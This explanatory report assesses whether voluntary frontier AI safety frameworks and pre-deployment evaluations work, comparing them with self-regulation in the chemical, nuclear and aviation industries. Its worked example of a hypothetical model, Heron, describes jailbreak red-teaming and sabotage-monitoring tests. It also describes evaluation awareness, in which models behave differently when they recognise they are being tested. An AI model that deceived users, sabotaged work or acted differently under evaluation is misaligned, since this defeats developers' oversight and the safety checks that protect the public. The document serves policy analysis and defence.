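# Do voluntary safety frameworks and pre-deployment evaluation work for frontier AI?

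## What the frameworks promise and how a pre-deployment evaluation works

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 the companies that build them have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out how a company will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

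Safety frameworks and pre-deployment evaluations are mostly voluntary. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

The frameworks rely heavily on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, isolating it from other computers, and protecting its weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). Models also increasingly work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. Tests therefore have to cover more, because an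 agent can cause harm directly as well as advise a person who intends harm.

### From two company policies to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic defined levels of capability, specified the protections each level would need, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

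OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which graded four kinds of risk (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's own autonomy) from low to critical. The company would release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop further only models that scored "high" or lower. It also admitted that its estimates of where these levels lie were speculative, since the research had barely begun.

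Governments then brought in more of the industry. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks. They included firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would name the thresholds at which it would regard a risk as "intolerable" unless mitigated, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies, not the two governments, would set these thresholds, which were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

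At that point, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that have published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

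The frameworks keep changing. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company rewrote its policy substantially in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. OpenAI replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began to rewrite version 2 in August 2026, after its model Astra came near a critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI also keeps a separate document to show how it meets new laws, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Version 2 sets out the whole procedure in unusual detail, so it is the main example here.

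### The if-then design

Nearly all the frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going further". They are appealing because they don't require anyone to agree today on how dangerous future models will be. A company that expects no trouble loses little by promising to act if trouble appears.

To write a framework, a company first chooses which risks to cover. By METR's list, eleven of the twelve frameworks include biological or chemical weapons, ten include cyberattack, and six include automated AI research. The worry about automated research is that models that speed up AI development will also bring new dangers sooner. Only three frameworks (Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's) name misalignment or loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot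 correct, though others cover related risks under headings such as autonomy.

OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible route to harm that would be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and immediate or irreparable. Tests must also be able to measure progress along that route. OpenAI dropped persuasion from version 2 of its framework on these grounds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second tier of "research categories", partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

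A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented one.

| Risk area (OpenAI, version 2) | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment, without people |
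| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

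These are descriptions in words, and most companies write theirs the same way. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with real danger. A phrase like "meaningful help" relates closely to the danger, but somebody has to judge what counts as meaningful.

Then the company tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds and applies the safeguards they require. If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external release, and strong security around the weights. At High in self-improvement, it requires only the security. At Critical, the most serious threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice, so its stated response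 is to halt further development until it has.

The last step is to review the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and decide whether to accept it. OpenAI does both internally, with different people responsible for each. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group; version 2 of the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the group and leadership, and can demand information and reverse a decision.

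### One model goes through the tests

Suppose a company has trained a new model, Heron, to work as an agent for programmers and laboratory scientists. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. The test team starts with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training. The procedure below mostly follows version 2 of OpenAI's framework, and the results are invented.

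The team first makes a variant of Heron that hardly ever refuses, because an ordinary model that declines to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it could answer the questions. Testers also give the variant its highest settings and the best available software for planning and tool use. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. If the company plans to publish Heron's weights, the testers should also retrain the model for the dangerous task, since an attacker could do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders will find better methods after release.

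Automated tests come first because they take few enough resources to repeat for every new version. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, formulating it and releasing it. They include tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Heron scores below the indicative threshold in cybersecurity but above it in biology. The team records these results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group asks for what OpenAI calls a "deep dive".

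In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model or break its defences, and they can follow up on its answers, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. For example, before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, access to successive snapshots of the model over several months, according to the company's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

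Expert probing doesn't show whether a novice would get further with the model than without it. An uplift trial tests this. The company recruits people with little training, gives some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources such as internet search, and compares how the two groups do on the same task. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR notes, alongside tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. If 40% of the people with Heron finish a harmless stand-in task and 25% of the others do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much uplift counts as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", the phrase in its threshold, so the advisory group weighs the trial together with all the other evidence.

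Sometimes an evaluation cannot establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A cautious company treats such a result as if the model had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this for biology in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

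The company does the same with Heron, then shifts its attention from what the model can do to whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI lists three claims a developer might defend against malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they have done much with it, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each claim needs its own test. Red-teamers attack the refusals and count how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. They also open new accounts after a ban to see how many go undetected. The team measures how long it takes to close a newly discovered jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. To test the safeguards against harm Heron might do on its own initiative, a red-teamer can act as a hostile agent while the team checks how much of the sabotage its monitoring catches. The results go into a Safeguards Report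 with an estimate of the remaining risk.

Tests of behaviour also ask whether Heron deceives its users or works around its restrictions. These tests are particularly vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and conclude that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

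Outside testers may repeat some of this work. OpenAI promises to involve them when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and "when available and feasible". Kumari found in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that developers do much of the testing themselves. Most outside testers get only brief, external access to a model, while an embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff.

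The advisory group can now recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. One such condition is staged release, in which the company starts with few users or limited functions and expands access in steps. The company releases Heron to a hundred vetted laboratories. On the same day it publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, results and safeguards. Most of what the public learns about this process will come from the card, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise such disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety.

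By then Heron may have been in use for months. Developers often use a model themselves long before releasing it, which is called internal deployment, and an agent can do damage at that stage or even during training. Version 2 partly allows for this. It covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it lets the company test a checkpoint during development if it foresees a severe risk. But the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development. OpenAI has moved toward the same view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally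 this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration, because AI is still far from the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People who disagree about whether the frameworks work are often answering different questions. One is whether a company's promises would be enough if it kept them all (adequacy). Another is whether the company keeps them (compliance). A third is whether the frameworks make disasters fewer or smaller (harm).

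Whether a framework is adequate, whether the company complies with it, and whether it prevents harm are separate questions. A company can fully keep a weak promise. It can break a promise by skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless. It can also follow a demanding framework in full and still release a dangerous model because the test missed the danger. Anyone can judge adequacy by reading the frameworks and comparing them with what other hazardous industries do, and several groups have scored them. Compliance is harder to check because much of the evidence is inside the companies, but in principle it can be established.

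Harm reduction is much harder to observe because the frameworks aim at events that are very rare and sometimes unprecedented. Suppose that catastrophes of the kind OpenAI defines occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The probability of seeing none in three years is $e^{-3\lambda}$, which stays above 5% for any $\lambda$ up to about 1. Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% standard, a rate of nearly one a year. Even if the frameworks had halved the annual risk from 2% to 1%, it would take many centuries to detect the change by counting catastrophes.

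There is no good comparison group either. The leading developers adopted frameworks at about the same time, and the signatories without one differ from them in many other ways, including how capable their models are. The lack of catastrophes in the early years is also weak evidence that the frameworks work. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, there was no catastrophe for the safeguards to prevent before then, and they have had less than two years in which they could have reduced severe harm.

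Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be exposed in the meantime. Without such data, researchers can still check the conditions that harm reduction depends on, such as whether tests find the abilities a model has and whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker. They can also study smaller failures, several of which companies disclosed in 2026.

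## When self-regulation works: theory and the experience of other industries

Other industries have relied on voluntary safety rules for decades, long enough for researchers to count accidents and measure pollution. Their experience gives some idea of when companies keep voluntary commitments, though it cannot establish whether AI companies' frameworks work.

### The case for voluntary rules and the case against

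The people who build a dangerous technology usually understand it better than any regulator. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended self-regulation for oil and gas drillers partly for this reason, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, recount. Companies can also change their own rules faster than a legislature can change a law. (A company can weaken its rules just as quickly, of course.)

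A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also lose staff and the trust of its customers. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how an industry scheme might control its members without formal penalties: executives can embarrass a lagging company in front of its peers, managers can absorb new norms, and companies can copy each other's good practices.

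The case against self-regulation starts with the incentive to cut safety work. A company that skips a month of testing gains a month of sales. If the model then causes a disaster, most of the victims will be people outside the company, and the public may blame the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that follow when one company's failure harms the whole industry. Bad performers may join a scheme to look better than they are (adverse selection). Members may adopt the rules on paper but not follow them (moral hazard). Others may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

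### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies have each promised to finish testing for dangerous capabilities before they release a model. Each can keep the promise or take a shortcut. The numbers below are one company's payoff, which includes its profit, reputation and own exposure to an accident. The other company faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival takes a shortcut |
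|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its promise | 6 | 2 |
| Company takes a shortcut | 8 | 3 |

If the rival keeps its promise, a company gets 8 by taking a shortcut and 6 by keeping its own promise. If the rival takes a shortcut, the company gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by keeping its promise. Each company therefore does better by taking a shortcut whatever the rival does, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless and each would prefer that both be careful.

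A penalty can change the outcome. The expected penalty for a shortcut, $f$, is the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it. A lone shortcut is now worth $8 - f$, which is less than 6 when $f$ is above 2. Keeping the promise is then also better against a rival that takes shortcuts, since $3 - f$ is less than 2. If inspectors catch only one shortcut in four, the penalty itself has to exceed 8, the company's entire payoff from a lone shortcut.

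Companies release many models, so they can also punish each other. Suppose each keeps its promise until the other breaks one, and takes shortcuts forever after. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise forever is worth $6/(1-\delta)$. Cheating now is worth 8 today and 3 in every later round, or $8 + 3\delta/(1-\delta)$. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

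$$6 \ge 8(1-\delta) + 3\delta, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge 0.4.$$

That condition is not demanding, but it assumes that the rival notices a shortcut at once. If the shortcut stays hidden for $k$ rounds, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.4$, which raises the required weight to about 0.63 for two rounds and 0.80 for four. The condition also assumes that the companies expect further rounds. A company that thinks the next model could decide the race has little reason to care about retaliation afterwards.

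The game changes if a lone shortcut is worth 5 instead of 8, perhaps because customers avoid a company that releases untested models, or because its managers fear what such a model might do inside the company. A company now does better to keep its promise if its rival does (6 against 5), but it still does better to take a shortcut if its rival takes one (3 against 2). Both outcomes are therefore stable, because neither company gains by changing alone when both are careful or when both are careless. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

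In a stag hunt, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it believes its rival will keep the promise with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $6q + 2(1-q)$ from keeping its own promise and $5q + 3(1-q)$ from taking a shortcut, so keeping the promise is better when $q$ is above one half. Punishment would still help, but the companies don't need it if each can see that the other is doing the tests. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that assurance doesn't help, because a company that is certain of its rival's honesty still gains by cheating.

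Companies' behaviour should indicate whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would cut corners even with a comfortable lead over careful rivals, and would resist inspection even if everyone else accepted it. In a stag hunt, a company would tend to breach its commitments after a rival did, or was rumoured to have done so, and would offer to accept inspection if others did the same. Some frameworks have clauses that tie safeguards to rivals' conduct, which fits a stag hunt, but these clauses also give an excuse to a company that wants to cheat anyway. Companies' statements about their willingness to be careful are weak evidence for the same reason. A more informative test would be to introduce inspection without adding penalties and see whether conduct improves. The chemical industry has come close to running this test.

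### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry in the US fell, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

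The programme resembled today's AI frameworks in several ways. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year and the chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

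King and Lenox used a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that US plants must report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, a period that includes the years just before the programme began.

King and Lenox found that large and well-known firms were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. After joining, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but the difference was small, about 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. It was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for permanent differences between firms, and they warn against concluding that the programme made members worse.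 They are more confident that it did not make them better. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from firms outside the programme. They suggest this may have been because Responsible Care turned public pressure towards firms that had not joined.

This result calls for caution because the statistical models explain only a few percent of the variation in firms' improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members did. But a later study with a different method, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a more negative conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, corrected for the fact that firms choose whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative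 to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so if the estimate is right, the increase offset nearly four years of normal progress.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but they argue that more hazardous firms joined, and that these firms' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the statistical correction for this difference. The effect is significant only at the 10% level, and another method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a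 year. The programme probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

In their slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme did better on accidents than on pollution because of what each goal was worth to the company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and workers want a safe plant anyway, so closer attention from management can achieve a lot. Cutting pollution requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the pollutants. In the terms of the game, companies gained little from shortcuts on accidents but a lot from shortcuts on pollution. If AI is similar, voluntary rules should work better against harm to the developer itself, such as an agent damaging the company's own systems, than against harm to strangers, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped build.

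The association eventually added inspection. In 2002 it announced a new management system, with outside verification of a new security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010.

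If the members had been in a stag hunt, waiting only for proof that others were doing their part, certification should have helped. It apparently didn't, which is some evidence, though not strong, for a prisoner's dilemma, at least on pollution. Rivals learn little about a company's emissions from a certificate for its management system, and accidents are rare enough that these methods could miss a real improvement.

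### The nuclear operators' institute

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear utilities founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police standards above the legal minimum. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed account of the institute, Rees credits self-regulation with transforming safety at US plants.

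INPO sends teams of experienced operators to every plant and reports their findings to the utility's chief executive. In 1991 these visits took place about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. INPO has no legal authority, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspects the same plants independently, and its inspectors must read INPO's reports. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice taken its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

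US reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012). Output measures reliability, and only indirectly safety. US plants also had no major accident in the nearly 33 years between Three Mile Island and the paper. By the same arithmetic as for AI catastrophes, that record is compatible with one major accident every 11 years. All the utilities joined INPO, so there is no group of plants outside it for comparison, and the NRC was also regulating the plants throughout.

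Taylor and Wolak attribute the success to the industry's incentives. Utilities can generate electricity without nuclear power, so a single disaster could lead the public to close every plant. As one chief executive told the others after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Government agencies also regulated the plants' revenue, so an owner could not gain much by taking risks. In the game, these incentives make it less attractive for one company to cut corners alone and give each company a reason to watch the others.

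The law also makes the utilities share the cost of an accident. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-666*, the Price-Anderson Act provides about $9 billion of cover per accident, mostly from premiums that utilities owe only after an accident happens. Devanney, in a blog that is very critical of the NRC, argues that this made the plants each other's insurers and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. If so, utilities had little choice but to join.

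Others in the industry put less weight on penalties. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the personal involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private peer reviews, and explicitly not to federal authority or fines. Jim Ellis, a former INPO chief executive, mentioned both peer pressure and sanctions in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In later slides, he called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". Every plant simultaneously had demanding peers, an insurer and a regulator, so their effects cannot be separated using the record.

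Privacy probably made the reviews franker, but it may also have left the public unaware of some safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation the regulator has real power but leaves much of the checking to the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information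 from the FAA, and that employees who were supposed to represent the agency had not always passed safety concerns on to it.

The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, a stronger power than INPO or the chemical association had, but it did not know enough to use it. The two crashes show that legal authority is of limited use when the regulator gets its facts from the company and from employees whose careers depend on the company. They don't prove that delegation can't work, since it had also coincided with decades of very safe flying.

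### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by his own Tuck School of Business, lists what effective schemes tend to have: a threat from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear industry also had shared liability. Frontier AI has some of this, but less than the nuclear industry had.

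Monitoring of AI developers is partial because most outside testers get only brief access. The industry has no equivalent of INPO's regular inspections of every operator by experienced peers. It also has nothing like the federal pollution database, which King and Lenox needed to discover that Responsible Care was failing. They stress that whoever enforces a scheme must be a well-informed outsider, but such people are scarce in AI.

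No industry body fines or expels AI companies for breaking their frameworks, though some new laws include fines. Regulators back companies' commitments in some places but not in others. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that EU law includes the power to withdraw systems that break the rules, while California's law requires incident reports but gives the state no power over releases. The UK's AI Security Institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

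AI companies do not share liability as nuclear utilities do. They do share a reputation to some extent, and there are few of them, which should make it easier for them to watch each other. But Taylor and Wolak argue that banks had less reason than nuclear utilities to restrain each other because people considered finance essential to the economy, so a crisis was unlikely to close the whole industry. AI companies may come to enjoy the same protection. Nobody regulates their revenue the way government agencies regulated that of nuclear plants, so the gain from being first can be very large.

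A shared reputation can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose the fish, whereas chemical companies that pollute lose mainly public goodwill. A trade association can protect that goodwill by changing public perception without reducing pollution.

Rost has tried to compare AI governance with other arrangements more systematically. He rates six of them on six questions from political theory: whether the people affected could accept the public reasons for decisions (legitimacy), whether an independent body can demand answers and impose consequences (accountability), whether outsiders can correct or stop a system (corrigibility), whether those affected can contest decisions (non-domination), whether the right level of government has authority (subsidiarity), and whether the arrangement would survive if one of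 its parts failed (resilience).

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
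| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Voluntary commitments by AI companies | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The voluntary commitments score worst, with four failing grades out of six, and medical devices score best. Rost particularly likes an arrangement in which a manufacturer and the US regulator agree in advance which changes to a device are allowed and which will require a new review. This is close to the if-then idea behind the AI frameworks, except that someone other than the company enforces it.

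I would not put much weight on the individual grades, and Rost himself offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

He made all 36 judgements alone, using a framework he designed. The voluntary commitments also cover the most capable systems in the sample, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from that of powerful AI. He writes that companies' self-reports are the only accountability mechanism, but outside testing also takes place.

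Using such ratings to judge effectiveness has a more basic problem. Several of the questions are about whether outsiders have authority over the arrangement, and in a voluntary scheme they have none, almost by definition. Rost also rates institutions' design rather than their performance. INPO kept its reports private and had no legal power, so it would probably have failed some of the same questions, yet the plants it inspected became much more reliable.

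## What the published frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, is one of the groups that have scored the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), scores all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gives the reasoning for each score.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification means finding what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to tell when a model is close to that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

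A framework gets 0% on a criterion if the company never mentions the subject and 100% if its commitment is exemplary, with five steps in between. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion is whether a company describes the most harm it is willing to risk in each area. Meta got 75% because it lists specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

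| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
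| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced.

A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more without inventing new provisions. That seems right, although 54% probably overstates what is feasible. Choosing the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that were mistakenly set too high. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies that are not among the five leading developers, and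 these companies may be under less pressure to keep their promises.

The gap between the median and the best provisions is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points. G42 has a formal risk committee of senior managers, and OpenAI and Naver give a board committee power over decisions, but most companies describe neither. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, so AI companies could adopt them now.

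In risk analysis the gap is only 22 points, because even the best provisions are weak. No company states what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, gives no probability, so it is compatible with accepting either a one in ten or a one in a million chance of such harm each year. No company scored above 10% for measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

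Some commitments are missing from nearly every framework. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Nine scored 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

### What the scores leave out

None of these percentages measures safety. A company will score badly if it tests carefully but publishes little, and well if it makes impressive promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues also check only whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company can score well for a threshold it has set far too high.

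Rankings depend on such choices. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a site that also considers the companies' wider practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The benchmark is demanding too. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and their engineers can often estimate how likely a failure is. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is that someone will start an epidemic with a model's help. Low marks for risk analysis therefore partly reflect gaps in the science, but a company can set up an internal audit without any advance in AI research.

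### Why a breach is hard to establish

Naver commits to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. An outsider who knew the test dates could usually tell whether Naver had kept this commitment. xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would disprove this. Amazon, by contrast, names the encryption standards it uses.

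Promises to stop are often just as flexible. In the August 2025 version of its framework, which SaferAI scored, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A critic would have to prove that a risk met both conditions, and even then xAI could do nothing without breaking its word, because it wrote only that it "may" act.

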